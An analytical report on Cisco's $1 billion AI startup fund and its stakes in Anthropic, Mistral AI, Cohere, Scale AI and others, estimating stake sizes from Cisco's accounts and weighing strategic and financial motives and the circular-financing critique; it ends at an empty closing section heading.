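# Cisco's $1 billion AI investment fund and its stakes in Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Scale AI

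## What the fund is and how Cisco invests in startups

In June 2024 Cisco, an American company that sells networking and security equipment, announced that it would invest $1 billion in artificial intelligence startups. It named three of them at the time: Cohere and Mistral AI, which build large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), and Scale AI, which supplies data and tools for training such systems. In March 2025 Cisco also joined a funding round of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Cisco therefore owns parts of several AI companies and also sells products that protect AI models against attack. It is hard to establish how much of these companies it owns and what it wants from the shares.

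Most of Cisco's revenue comes from networking equipment, such as the switches and routers that carry data between computers. For the fiscal year ended 25 July 2026, Cisco (2026) reported revenue of $63.3 billion. Networking brought in $34.7 billion, services $15.0 billion, security $8.2 billion, collaboration products such as video-meeting software $4.3 billion, and software that monitors computer systems (observability) $1.1 billion.

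Cisco buys shares in startups through its corporate venture arm, Cisco Investments. Unlike an ordinary venture capital firm, which raises money from outsiders and owes them a return, Cisco Investments invests its parent's money and answers to its parent. Derek Idemoto, who joined Cisco in 2007, runs both Cisco Investments and the team that buys whole companies. According to Cisco's company profile *Derek Idemoto*, he has led more than 100 acquisitions and investments worth over $50 billion. About half of that sum was spent on Splunk, a security and monitoring company that Cisco bought for $28 billion. The venture arm's holdings are smaller and far more numerous, with more than 250 active investments in June 2025, according to *This is what matters most in startups* (2025), an interview with Idemoto in the Sunday Times, a South African newspaper.

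### Four investment terms

In 2024, Cisco bought a minority stake (a shareholding too small to control the company) in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. *CoreWeave sells minority stakes to investors, strategics Cisco, Pure Storage* (Shih, 2024) described the deal as a secondary share sale, in which existing shareholders sell some of their shares and the company receives no new money.

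A *strategic investment* is a stake that an investor buys to help its own business as well as to earn a return. Cisco (2025) used the term for its investment in World Labs, a startup whose AI models generate and interpret three-dimensional scenes. Cisco chooses the label, so it is evidence of how the company wants people to see a deal, but only weak evidence of how the deal works.

A *commitment* is money that an investor has said it will invest but may not yet have paid out. Cisco had $0.3 billion of funding commitments at the end of July 2025, most of them connected with its stakes in private companies, according to its annual accounts as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*.

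A company's *post-money valuation* is the value investors give it in a funding round, including the new money. Cisco and others invested $640 million in Groq, a maker of AI chips, at a post-money valuation of $2.8 billion. Together, the new investors bought about 23% of the company ($640 million divided by $2.8 billion). Calculating Cisco's own share would require knowing how much of the $640 million came from Cisco.

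### The announcement of 4 June 2024

Cisco launched the fund at its annual customer conference in Las Vegas. Its stated aim was to "expand and develop secure, reliable and trustworthy AI solutions" (Cisco, 2024). The company said it had already committed nearly $200 million of the $1 billion and was investing in Cohere, Mistral AI and Scale AI, "among others".

Cisco Investments' web page *AI Fund* describes a more commercial purpose, which is to help startups develop AI technology that Cisco can integrate into its existing infrastructure and products. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company that sells security has an obvious interest in AI that its customers trust. But a fund meant to make AI trustworthy in general might well back work that Cisco could never sell, and the second description leaves little room for that.

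Cisco was already investing in AI before it announced the fund. It had made more than 20 AI-focused acquisitions and investments in the preceding years, and Reuters' *Cisco launches $1 billion AI fund and makes first investments* placed it among several large technology firms hurrying to buy into small AI companies. The announcement gave this activity a name and a dollar figure. The $1 billion is modest beside Cisco's research and development budget, which Idemoto put at around $7.5 billion for fiscal 2023 in launch remarks reported in CRN's *Cisco Unveils $1B AI Startup Investment Fund, New AI Partnership With Nvidia*. By fiscal 2026 that budget had reached $9.6 billion, so the whole fund, spread over several years, equals roughly a tenth of what Cisco now spends on research and development in one year.

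When Cisco launched its $1 billion fund, it had committed about a fifth of the money, or "nearly $200 million". That amount covered Cohere, Mistral AI, Scale AI and other companies that Cisco did not name, so the three named companies cannot have accounted for more than that between them. Scale AI's funding round the month before also totaled $1 billion, but that money came from all the investors in the round, of which Cisco was the largest strategic investor.

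Most of the $1 billion was a public statement of intent, so Cisco remained free to invest it faster or slower, or to exceed it. Cisco's accounts put its funding commitments at $0.2 billion on 27 July 2024, less than eight weeks after the launch. That figure would have been several times larger if Cisco had been contractually bound to invest the other $800 million. Mark Patterson, then Cisco's chief strategy officer and now its chief financial officer, suggested that the company might invest more than $1 billion. In CRN's *Cisco Chief Strategy Officer Patterson*, an interview from the week of the launch, he called the fund "just the start for us" but declined to say how many further deals were coming, or when.

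### How Cisco chooses startups and what it offers them

Idemoto explained how Cisco chooses startups on launch day in Cisco Investments' *Giving $1B Some Perspective*. Cisco looks for startups that meet its customers' current or future needs in ways that complement its existing products. It prefers companies working on hard technical problems, which Idemoto thinks often lead to the largest advances, and it wants exceptionally talented people doing that work. It also looks for cultural fit, by which Idemoto meant that a startup should share Cisco's values and expect a long partnership.

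These considerations are sensible, but nearly any investor could adopt them. None comes with a threshold, so an outsider cannot use them to predict which startups Cisco will back. They also don't fully match the fund's stated aim, because Idemoto did not list any check on the security or reliability of a startup's AI. Cisco may well make such checks, since investors routinely examine a company before buying into it. The fund's web page names security and reliability among six principles of responsible AI, but those principles describe Cisco's own approach. Cisco did not set a standard that a company must meet to receive money from the fund, either on that page or in the launch-day interview.

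Customer need appears to be Cisco's main test for an investment. A year after the fund's launch, Idemoto told the Sunday Times that a startup's AI story "needs to connect with enterprise priorities", meaning what large organisations want to buy. By then, two thirds of new investments were going to companies built around AI from the start. The rest went to companies in fields such as cybersecurity and observability, whose products often included some AI.

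Price also affects how Cisco structures its deals. Idemoto told analysts in 2024 that the largest AI companies had valuations that "I can't calculate with multiples". Multiples are the ratios of price to revenue or profit that investors usually use to judge whether a company is expensive. Patterson told CRN that at such prices, shareholders would want to see a sound return before Cisco bought a company outright. A minority stake with a partnership costs much less and still gives Cisco a relationship with the company.

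The startup, for its part, gets help with sales as well as money. Cisco Investments has a portfolio development team for this purpose, and it offers help in three forms:

- Selling with Cisco: the startup gains access to Cisco's customers and works alongside its sales teams.
- Selling to Cisco: the team introduces the startup to the people inside Cisco who might buy its product. Mistral AI is an example, since Cisco has been building its models into the work of predicting which customers may not renew their contracts.
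- Selling through Cisco: the startup can reach customers by way of the tens of thousands of resellers and other partners that already sell Cisco's products.

Patterson told CRN that none of the first three companies had an "enterprise go-to-market", a sales operation able to reach large organisations. The claim is a little surprising for Cohere and Mistral AI, since Cisco's announcement described both as making models for businesses. It makes more sense as a comparison with Cisco, whose partners, according to Idemoto, put "300,000 feet on the street". The revenue that the arrangement has produced for any startup is not public. In *Year in Review*, the venture arm's account of 2025, Neetta Shetty, its head of portfolio development, wrote only that Cisco had become a customer and design partner of "several portfolio companies".

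Cisco gets information in return for its investments. In a June 2025 interview for Techzine's *Behind Cisco's billion-dollar AI investment strategy*, Idemoto said that being a shareholder was not enough, and that Cisco observes the board "in most cases". A board observer attends directors' meetings and hears the company's plans but has no vote. Idemoto did not name the companies where Cisco has this right. He added that even a failed investment can be useful as an early warning that a market may not develop as Cisco expected.

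Cisco sometimes goes on to buy startups it has invested in. It invested in Robust Intelligence, which worked on the security of AI models, and later acquired it. The team then helped build AI Defense, which Cisco launched in January 2025. Idemoto told the Sunday Times that by the time Cisco makes such a purchase, it has already seen how the team operates and how well the product scales. When asked in 2024 whether companies in the AI fund might become acquisition targets, Patterson said, "Could be, certainly."

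### The fund since its launch

By June 2025 the fund had made "a couple dozen" investments, Idemoto told Techzine. That is about a tenth of Cisco Investments' portfolio by number. He also mentioned Anthropic; Groq, which makes chips; CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; GetReal, which detects deepfakes (faked voices and video); and Fiddler, which monitors AI systems in use. That month, Cisco Investments' *Startup Snapshot* (2025) listed a new holding, Maven AGI, which makes software agents that carry out tasks for businesses.

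World Labs followed in November 2025. Founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, it is more like Mistral AI or Anthropic than most of the later holdings because it develops foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. Cisco did not disclose how much it had invested, and its announcement did not mention the AI fund, a recurring omission. Idemoto's review of 2025 covers World Labs, Lightning AI, the quantum-networking company Qunnect and the identity-security company SpecterOps, among others, but does not identify which investments came from the fund, so the "couple dozen" cannot be listed reliably.

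The review also covers exits, the events that let an investor turn its shares into cash, usually a stock-market listing or the sale of the company. Idemoto counted "one of the largest tech IPOs of 2025" among them but did not name it. CoreWeave, which listed in March 2025, fits the description. If he meant CoreWeave, the exit did not end Cisco's investment. Large investors must report their holdings of American listed shares every quarter, and Cisco still reported CoreWeave shares for the first quarter of 2026, when they made up about 26% of the holdings it disclosed, according to 13foresight, a website that compiles these filings.

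Cisco has not published how much of the $1 billion it has spent. Idemoto gave no figure in his review, written about twenty months after the launch, and in August 2026 Cisco reported only what the whole company had paid for stakes of this kind. That total still puts some limits on how much the fund could have spent. The table combines the August 2026 results with the earlier accounts on edgar.tools. Cisco's fiscal years end in late July.

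| Fiscal year | Paid for stakes in private companies ($ million) | Money returned from such stakes ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 175 | 194 |
| 2022 | 186 | 237 |
| 2023 | 185 | 90 |
| 2024 | 284 | 202 |
| 2025 | 383 | 306 |
| 2026 | 946 | 270 |

Cisco paid a total of $667 million for stakes in private companies, AI or not, in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Unless some of the fund's deals date from before August 2023, it cannot have paid out more than two thirds of its $1 billion by July 2025. The true figure was probably well below that, because the venture arm was also investing in other fields. In fiscal 2026, spending on private stakes rose to almost two and a half times the previous year's level, bringing the total for the two full fiscal years since the fund's launch to $1.33 billion. That is enough to have used up the fund if about three quarters went to AI startups, but Cisco has not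 disclosed their share.

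## The four stakes and what is known about their size and value

Cisco has not disclosed how many shares it holds in Cohere, Mistral AI, Scale AI or Anthropic, or what it paid for them. The public terms of the funding rounds include the price of a share but not the number that Cisco bought. In the table, the 2024 amounts and valuations come from VentureBeat's report on the fund's launch, and the terms of Anthropic's 2025 round come from Anthropic (2025).

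| Company | Round Cisco joined | Raised from all investors | Valuation | Cisco's disclosed role | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | June 2024 | $450 million | $5 billion | Investor alongside Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures and PSP Investments | Raised $500 million at $6.8 billion in August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | June 2024 | About $600 million | About $6 billion | Investor | Raised €1.7 billion at €11.7 billion in September 2025 |
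| Scale AI | Series F, May 2024 | $1 billion | $13.8 billion | Largest strategic investor | Meta bought 49% in June 2025 |
| Anthropic | Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Participant in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners | Valued at $965 billion in May 2026; has filed for a stock-market listing |

Mistral AI was still raising money when Cisco announced its investment, so the figures for that round are the ones VentureBeat reported in advance.

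Cisco invested in Anthropic in March 2025, nine months after the fund's launch, though some lists mistakenly include Anthropic among the fund's first holdings. The mistake is understandable because Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, attributed the stake to the AI fund. Anthropic was worth far less in June 2024, when the fund launched, than in March 2025, so assuming the earlier date overstates Cisco's gain.

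### How large the stakes could be

Cisco had committed nearly $200 million by the fund's launch. If all of it had gone to a single company, it would have bought 4% of Cohere, 3.3% of Mistral AI or 1.4% of Scale AI. The real stakes must have been smaller because several companies shared the money, although Cisco could have added to them later.

Anthropic's announcement gives only a loose upper limit on the stake Cisco bought in the Series E round. All the investors in the round together bought 5.7% of the company ($3.5 billion divided by $61.5 billion), and Cisco was one of at least nine. Cisco Investments' *Anthropic*, the venture arm's web page on the holding, lists the company's founders and describes its research but gives no amount, date or value for the investment.

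Cisco's cash-flow figures greatly narrow the possible size of its Anthropic stake. According to its May 2026 results release (Cisco, 2026), Cisco spent $128 million on unlisted shares of every kind in the quarter that ended on 26 April 2025, when Anthropic's Series E took place. If it paid for its Anthropic shares in that quarter, it bought at most 0.21% of the company. Some of the payment may have fallen in the following quarter, when Cisco spent another $118 million on unlisted shares, which would raise the maximum to 0.4%. Cisco was also investing in other startups during those months, so the true figure was probably well below either limit.

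Cisco may have bought more Anthropic shares since, but Anthropic (2025) does not name it among the investors in the September 2025 Series F round, nor does Anthropic (2026) for the May 2026 Series H round. Both lists cover only "significant investors", so a small purchase could have gone unmentioned. Any Series F purchase must have been small, because Cisco spent only $65 million on all unlisted shares in the half-year that included the round. A purchase in the February 2026 Series G round is harder to rule out, because Cisco spent $634 million on unlisted shares that quarter.

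### What Meta's purchase meant for Scale AI's shareholders

Scale AI is the only one of the four companies through which Cisco probably received cash from an outside buyer. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, at a valuation of around $29 billion. Scale AI said it would distribute the proceeds to its shareholders, who would also keep their shares.

An investor who had put $10 million into the May 2024 round owned about 0.072% of Scale AI. If the company paid out all of Meta's money in proportion to shareholdings, that investor received about $10.4 million and still had shares worth about the same amount at Meta's price. That price may overstate the shares' value, because Scale AI's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta as part of the deal, and AI developers that compete with Meta had a new reason to take their business elsewhere.

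Cisco's accounts are consistent with such a payment. In the quarter to 26 July 2025, Cisco received $198 million back from its unlisted holdings, up from $14 million in the quarter before. Scale AI is unlikely to have supplied all of it, because at the payout rate above, Cisco would have needed to invest about $191 million in Scale AI, leaving almost nothing of its first $200 million for Cohere, Mistral AI and the others.

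The later rounds in the table raised the value of Cisco's shares in Cohere and Mistral AI but gave Cisco no cash. Investors valued Cohere at $6.3 billion before adding their $500 million, so shares bought at the $5 billion valuation had gained about a quarter in 14 months. Mistral AI's valuation before new money was €10 billion, so its shares had gained at least 70%.

### How the value of an Anthropic holding has grown

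Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, from $61.5 billion to $965 billion. Cisco's shares in Anthropic rose by less because of *dilution*: each new round issued shares to new investors, which reduced the percentage that existing shareholders owned.

Suppose that Cisco had put $10 million into Series E, a round number chosen only to show the calculation. It would have owned 0.01626% of Anthropic. In Series F the new investors put in $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion, so they received 13/183 of the company and everyone else kept the remaining 92.9% of what they had. The same step applies to each later round:

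| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | Part of the stake kept | Stake afterwards | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | n/a | 0.01626% | $10.0 million |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 92.9% | 0.01511% | $27.6 million |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 92.1% | 0.01391% | $52.9 million |
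| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 93.3% | 0.01298% | $125.2 million |

In a single line, the calculation is:

10 × (965/61.5) × (1 − 13/183) × (1 − 30/380) × (1 − 65/965) ≈ 125

Each dollar invested in Series E was therefore worth about $12.50 at the May 2026 price. If Cisco had put all $128 million it spent on unlisted shares that quarter into Series E, its holding would have been worth $1.6 billion.

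This method somewhat overstates the result because it ignores shares that Anthropic issued outside these rounds, such as those for its staff. If those had diluted earlier investors by another 10%, the $10 million would have become about $113 million. The method also treats all shares as equal, although investors in late rounds often negotiate better terms, such as the right to get their money back first if the company is sold for a low price. Nobody had offered to buy Cisco's shares at the Series H price, which new investors paid for a small part of Anthropic and which the valuation applies to the whole company.

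### How Cisco accounts for unlisted shares

The *carrying value* of an asset is the amount its owner records for it in the accounts. This is easy to determine for a listed share, which has a market price every trading day, but shares in a private company may go a year or more without a sale.

US accounting rules offer a way around this, called the *measurement alternative*. The owner records the stake at the price it paid, lowers this carrying value if the investment has lost value (an impairment), and otherwise changes it only when someone buys the same or a similar share in the same company. The carrying value is then based on the new price. Cisco also estimates the effect of any difference in rights between its shares and those sold, so a new funding round may not raise the carrying value by the full increase in price.

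Gains under this rule come in jumps. A startup can double its business over a year with no effect on Cisco's accounts, and a new funding round can then add the whole increase in a single quarter.

According to Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, the company's unlisted holdings had a carrying value of $2.1 billion on 24 January 2026. Of that, $0.7 billion fell under the measurement alternative and another $0.7 billion was in private equity funds, which Cisco carries at its share of each fund's reported net assets. Cisco did not break down the remaining $0.7 billion by accounting rule. It also did not name any of the companies, so it is unclear which group Anthropic belongs to.

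Cisco also reports cumulative adjustments to the value of its measurement-alternative holdings. By January 2026, amid an AI investment boom, upward adjustments totaled $278 million and downward ones $601 million, a net write-down of $323 million. The Anthropic calculation may give too favorable an impression of Cisco's holdings because it covers a single, extremely successful company.

The upward total can also be used to estimate the maximum size of the Anthropic stake. It rose by $83 million, from $195 million, in the half-year that included Series F, when each $10 million of Series E shares gained $17.6 million. If Cisco held its stake under the measurement alternative and applied the full price increase, it paid at most about $47 million for the stake, or 0.08% of the company. The maximum would be lower if any other holding also went up.

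The stake could have been larger if Cisco held it under another accounting rule, in which case the $83 million has no bearing on it. Cisco may also have sold other shares during the half-year and removed their past increases from the running total, which would hide part of the Anthropic gain. A small stake is the simplest explanation, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

### The investment gains of fiscal 2026

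Cisco's gains on investments rose from $187 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,398 million in fiscal 2026, or about 9% of its pre-tax profit. More than half of the fiscal 2026 gains came in the last three months. The table shows these gains alongside what Cisco spent on unlisted shares and the timing of Anthropic's funding rounds.

| Period | Gains on investments ($ million) | Paid for unlisted shares ($ million) | Anthropic round |
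|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 187 | 383 | Series E |
| Half-year to 24 January 2026 | 256 | 65 | Series F |
| Quarter to 25 April 2026 | 273 | 634 | Series G |
| Quarter to 25 July 2026 | 869 | 247 | Series H |
| Fiscal 2026 | 1,398 | 946 | Series F, G and H |

Anthropic may account for much of the $869 million gain, since Series H more than doubled its share price in that quarter. The gain seems to have come mostly from unlisted holdings. Cisco's listed shares were worth only $359 million in January, and they sit in a balance-sheet line with its bonds. That line shrank by $857 million in the last quarter, close to the $816 million that Cisco withdrew from it through sales and repayments, so it is unlikely to have included a large gain. "Other assets", the line where companies normally put unlisted stakes, grew by almost $1.1 billion.

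But a Series E stake large enough to explain the whole gain does not fit easily with Cisco's other figures. Each $10 million invested in March 2025 gained about $72 million in Series H, so a gain of $869 million would require an investment of about $120 million. That is nearly everything Cisco spent on unlisted shares in the quarter when it bought the stake. A stake of that size would also have gained about $300 million in Series G, more than the $273 million that Cisco reported on all its investments for that period. Losses on other investments could explain the difference, but it is more likely that the stake was smaller and that other companies contributed to the gain.

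A later purchase would change the calculation. Shares bought in Series G gained 137% when Series H set a new price three months later. If Cisco had spent all of that quarter's $634 million on Anthropic, it would have gained $868 million, almost exactly the reported amount. The match is probably a coincidence, because it would require that Cisco bought no other unlisted shares in those three months and that none of its other investments gained or lost value in the next three.

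Much of that spending could also well have gone to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI (2026) named Cisco Investments and Nvidia as strategic investors in a $20 billion round completed on 6 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted that the company did not say how much each investor had contributed. Cisco cannot have paid xAI more than $65 million by 24 January, because that was its total spending on unlisted shares over the half-year. But its funding commitments had grown from $0.3 billion in July 2025 to $0.7 billion by then. A large commitment to xAI, paid in the following weeks, would explain both that growth and the $634 million, though Cisco has not confirmed this.

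The xAI stake could also have contributed to the gains. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts xAI's valuation in the January round at $230 billion. It adds, citing Reuters, that xAI's investors later received shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in a merger that valued xAI at $250 billion. Any later rise in SpaceX's value would have benefited Cisco. At least two of Cisco's holdings could therefore have produced large gains in 2026, but Cisco reports only the total.

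Cisco's results for the October quarter showed no sign of another gain that large. It reported earnings of $1.14 a share under standard accounting rules, according to EconoTimes (2026), and adjusted earnings of $1.40. Cisco excludes investment gains from adjusted earnings and does not try to forecast them, so a large gain should make standard earnings beat their forecast by much more than adjusted earnings do. That happened in the July quarter, when standard earnings beat the forecast by at least 12 cents a share and adjusted earnings by at most 6. In the October quarter, standard earnings beat the forecast by 4 to 6 cents and adjusted earnings by 6 to 8. An unexpected cost could have masked another such gain, but the cost would have had to be large, since the $869 million gain was worth 22 cents a share before tax.

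Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could reveal how much Cisco owns. Anthropic filed an amended registration document for the listing in November 2026. Such documents must identify shareholders with more than 5% of a company, but Cisco's stake is probably far smaller. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, though, Cisco would have to include any it still owned at the end of the quarter in its quarterly report of American listed holdings, as it does with CoreWeave. The report would give their number and market value.

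## Whether the investments are strategic or mainly financial

Cisco gained $1.4 billion on its investments in fiscal 2026, but its executives had not presented the AI fund as a way to make money on shares. "Everybody yawns when you hear about a billion dollars in AI these days," Chuck Robbins said at the launch, according to VentureBeat. He said Cisco's approach was different because it would develop products with the companies it backed. Patterson told CRN that week, "we're not looking to just invest."

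Put together from their remarks and the launch announcement, Cisco's argument has three premises:

1. Large organisations want to adopt AI and need help doing it.
2. Owning part of an AI company opens up joint development that an ordinary supply contract would not.
3. Cisco can own parts of competing AI developers and still be what Cisco called "an agnostic provider", a supplier that works with every maker's models and favours none.

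The first premise is easy to accept. Patterson described customers under pressure to move fast on AI who had "no idea what my use case is" and could not tell what it would cost. Cisco sells that kind of help, so he had an interest in saying this, but the claim was hardly controversial in 2024. However, the premise gives Cisco no reason to buy shares, since Cisco could help the same customers with products from companies in which it has no stake.

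The case for owning shares therefore depends on the second premise, which is hard to reconcile with the third. If a stake leads to joint products that Cisco could not get otherwise, Cisco will offer its customers more from the developers it part-owns than from the rest. It could be completely neutral only if the stakes made little difference to what it builds.

### What Cisco has built with the four companies

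The Mistral AI stake best supports Cisco's position that its investments are strategic. In February 2025, eight months after the fund's launch, Cisco (2025) announced an "AI Renewals Agent" that the two companies had developed together. Cisco's staff prepare a proposal before a customer's contract comes up for renewal, using information from more than 50 sources. The agent collects and summarises this information and recommends what to offer.

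Much of the technical work was turning plain-language requests into database queries, according to Mistral AI's *Transforming the CX experience*. The customer data had to stay on Cisco's premises, and general-purpose models contained little information about Cisco's business. So engineers from both companies worked on fine-tuning (training an existing model further on specialised material) and on running the system across Cisco's own AI chips.

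Cisco forecast that the agent could cut the time spent preparing a renewal by up to 20%, and Mistral AI's account of the project also gives this figure only as an estimate. In August 2026 Robbins said that generative AI and agents were "driving higher renewal rates" (Roche, 2026, *Cisco Resolves 145,000 Support Cases Using Agentic AI*), but he did not mention Mistral AI or say how much higher the rates were. Roche added that Cisco's AI figures mostly measured efficiency and did not show that customers were getting better outcomes.

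The project also probably did not need a shareholding. A developer can sell any large company the service of adapting a model to its data, and neither company mentions Cisco's stake in its account of the agent. According to CRN's *Cisco Partners with AI Startup Mistral AI To Speed Product Renewal Times*, Cisco was one of about 40 investors in Mistral AI, so it probably got Mistral AI's attention more as a large customer than as a shareholder.

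There is less evidence about the other three. Cisco does not appear to have announced any product built with Cohere, which is a little surprising given that Cohere makes security-focused models for large organisations. Scale AI is harder to judge because any work it did for Cisco could have gone into developing Cisco's own models without being announced. Cisco's publicly known work with Anthropic seems to be limited to security.

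### Cisco's work with OpenAI

Cisco has no known stake in OpenAI, but the two companies work together closely. Cisco was an early design partner for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to ChannelLife's *Cisco partners with OpenAI to boost AI coding innovation with Codex* (2025). That meant trying Codex on Cisco's own products and telling OpenAI what needed to change. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published results from several Cisco teams:

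- Codex analysed how more than 15 connected code repositories were being compiled. Cisco used its findings to cut build times by about 20%, saving over 1,500 engineering hours a month.
- On large C and C++ codebases, automated repair with Codex raised the rate at which Cisco resolved defects by 10 to 15 times.
- Splunk's engineers used Codex to move several user interfaces to a new version of React, a common web framework, in days where they would have expected weeks.

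OpenAI sells Codex and did not explain how Cisco measured these gains, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But they come from a tool in everyday use, while the 20% for the renewals agent was a forecast.

OpenAI also credits Cisco's feedback with shaping Codex's security controls and its handling of long-running tasks. This is the kind of joint development that Robbins said investment would make possible. In June 2026, Cisco built Codex into Cloud Control, its new platform for running and defending computer networks, so that customers could create applications by describing them in ordinary language (Cisco, 2026). The announcement did not mention Cohere, Mistral AI or Scale AI.

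The relationship also extends to hardware. In May 2025, Cisco (2025) announced a memorandum under which it is to supply networking, security and monitoring products for OpenAI's workloads at an AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

Cisco does not need a stake in an AI company to collaborate closely with it. According to CRN, Idemoto told analysts at the launch that dealing with the largest AI companies took "the full force of Cisco, the balance sheet and the partnership", but with OpenAI the partnership alone seems to have been enough.

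A weaker version of the second premise could still be true. OpenAI had its own reasons to want a demanding corporate user for Codex. A smaller developer with few engineers to spare might be more reluctant to work closely with one customer, and Cisco's money and sales network could help persuade it. The Mistral AI project may be an example, but there is no way to know whether it would have happened without the investment.

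On this evidence, the stakes look more financial in their results than in their intent. Cisco chose companies that its customers might need and offered those companies help with sales, which a purely financial investor would have less reason to do. But outside security, the visible benefit from Cohere, Scale AI and Anthropic has so far been the rise in their share value. Cisco may also be learning a lot from sitting in on board meetings, which would be a strategic benefit that outsiders wouldn't see.

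### How neutral Cisco is

Cisco's products seem to be open to many developers' models. Robbins said in August 2026 that Circuit, Cisco's AI assistant for staff, automatically sends each task to a suitable language model. Cloud Control combines outside models with one that Cisco trained on its own networking data, and customers can connect their agents to more than 50 outside platforms and tools. Cisco did choose a single developer's tool for building applications in Cloud Control, but it has no known stake in that developer.

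Cisco also has little financial reason to steer customers towards one developer. If it owned 0.2% of Anthropic, a $1 billion rise in Anthropic's value would be worth $2 million to Cisco, a trivial sum compared with its revenue. Cisco also owns shares in Anthropic's competitors, including xAI, so it might gain nothing overall if one of these companies won business from another.

However, Cisco Investments mildly favours the startups it backs by helping them with sales. Customers can reasonably expect Cisco's equipment to work with any model, but they should not assume that its sales staff are equally keen to introduce every developer.

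### What journalists and analysts said

Most coverage of the launch repeated Cisco's case without testing it. Reuters' report, which TechCentral republished, traced the rush to invest in small AI firms to the release of ChatGPT. VentureBeat gave Robbins's and Idemoto's explanations at length. ITPro's *Cisco just launched a $1 billion investment fund for AI startups* reported Patterson's view that AI companies wanted Cisco for its connections to large organisations. None of the three addressed whether Cisco needed to buy shares to form these partnerships.

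There was some independent judgement, mainly about the fund's size. Fierce Network's *Cisco aims to become an AI avenger with $1B fund* complained that corporate funds like this one were not aimed specifically at American startups and were tiny beside foreign governments' spending. It cited a $47.5 billion Chinese fund, expected to focus on AI chips, and a reported Saudi plan for $40 billion. That is a fair point about competition between countries, but has little bearing on whether the fund helps Cisco. The article's comparison with IBM's $500 million fund for AI startups, half the size of Cisco's, is more useful.

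Aragon Research's *Cisco Doubles Down on AI, Infrastructure, WAN Monitoring and Security* called the fund "a good move" but said one could argue that $1 billion was nowhere near enough. Aragon wanted Cisco to keep buying AI applications and capabilities, especially for networking and security. Forrester's *Insights From Cisco Live 2024* mentioned the fund only briefly. Forrester found Cisco's AI plans "modest and achievable" and said Cisco had more work to do on innovation, since competitors already had, or customers expected, many of the features it announced.

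These judgments all date from around the fund's launch, before Cisco had any results. Later coverage has dealt with particular deals and Cisco's sales, and independent assessments of the fund's results are hard to find.

### The circular financing objection

Since 2025, critics of the AI boom have worried about *circular financing*, in which a supplier invests in a company that buys the supplier's products. If a supplier invests $100 million in a startup that then spends $60 million on its equipment, the supplier reports $60 million in sales. It records the $100 million as an asset rather than a cost, because it received shares in return. Its business looks stronger than it is, because it funded the orders itself. If the startup fails, the supplier loses both a customer and the value of its shares.

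Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has drawn the most criticism. In September, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had added to fears of a bubble. Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game* described a similar arrangement in which Microsoft and Nvidia invested about $15 billion in Anthropic, which was to spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

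Cisco comes up in this debate mostly as a historical warning. During the telecoms boom around 2000, equipment makers lent young internet and telephone companies money to buy more equipment. Cisco promised $2.4 billion in such loans, Nortel extended $3.1 billion and Lucent committed $8.1 billion, according to a Columbia University blog post. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who compares Nvidia's deals with these loans, counts 47 American local telephone carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Cisco, briefly the world's most valuable company, lost about 80% of its value in the crash.

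Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, said in 2025 that she feared the AI industry would have its own "Cisco moment" within two years (Fortune, 2025). Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, has also cited Cisco in 2000 as a warning about Nvidia. Neither was discussing Cisco's AI fund, and no prominent critic seems to have applied the objection to it.

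The objection would be weak for the four companies unless they buy a lot of Cisco's equipment. Cisco's announcement of the first three investments did not mention any equipment sales to them. In the renewals project, Cisco was the one using Mistral AI's product. Any money Cisco pays for Mistral AI's models adds to Mistral AI's revenue and so supports the value of Cisco's stake in the company, but a single internal tool is unlikely to matter much to a company of that size.

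The sums are also small for Cisco. If startups had spent the entire $1 billion on its products in one year, that would have been 1.6% of its fiscal 2026 revenue. By comparison, UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* estimated that the OpenAI arrangement could represent up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue, which the bank considered significant but "not overwhelming". Unlike with the loans of 2000, a startup never has to repay money raised by selling shares, and Cisco profits if the company does well.

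A small investment can still help Cisco win a much larger order. xAI is the most relevant holding here because it has rapidly expanded its data centres, according to Converge Digest's *xAI Raises $20B in Upsized Series E, Supported by NVIDIA, Cisco* (2026), and they need a lot of networking equipment. If xAI buys that equipment from Cisco, the investment would fit the definition of circular financing.

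Cisco is probably more exposed to circular deals that other companies finance. It expects $9 billion of AI infrastructure revenue in fiscal 2027 from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Q1 2027* (2026). Part of the demand for those data centres comes from AI developers spending investors' money. If investors stopped funding those developers, Cisco could lose sales worth several times its fund, even if it had never bought a share in an AI company.

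Robbins has responded to the broader comparison with 2000, but apparently not to the charge of circular financing. According to Capacity, he said "the answer is probably yes" when asked whether AI is a bubble, but he expects strong companies to emerge from it, as they did from the internet bubble. In The Verge's *Cisco CEO Chuck Robbins wants data centers in space*, an interview from spring 2026, he argued that much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s sat unused for years, whereas new AI data centres run at full capacity from the first day. Such heavy use is good evidence that people want the computing power at today's prices, but weaker evidence that they would pay enough to cover its full cost, because investors' money helps AI developers keep those prices low.

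## Whether Cisco can judge the security of models made by companies it part-owns

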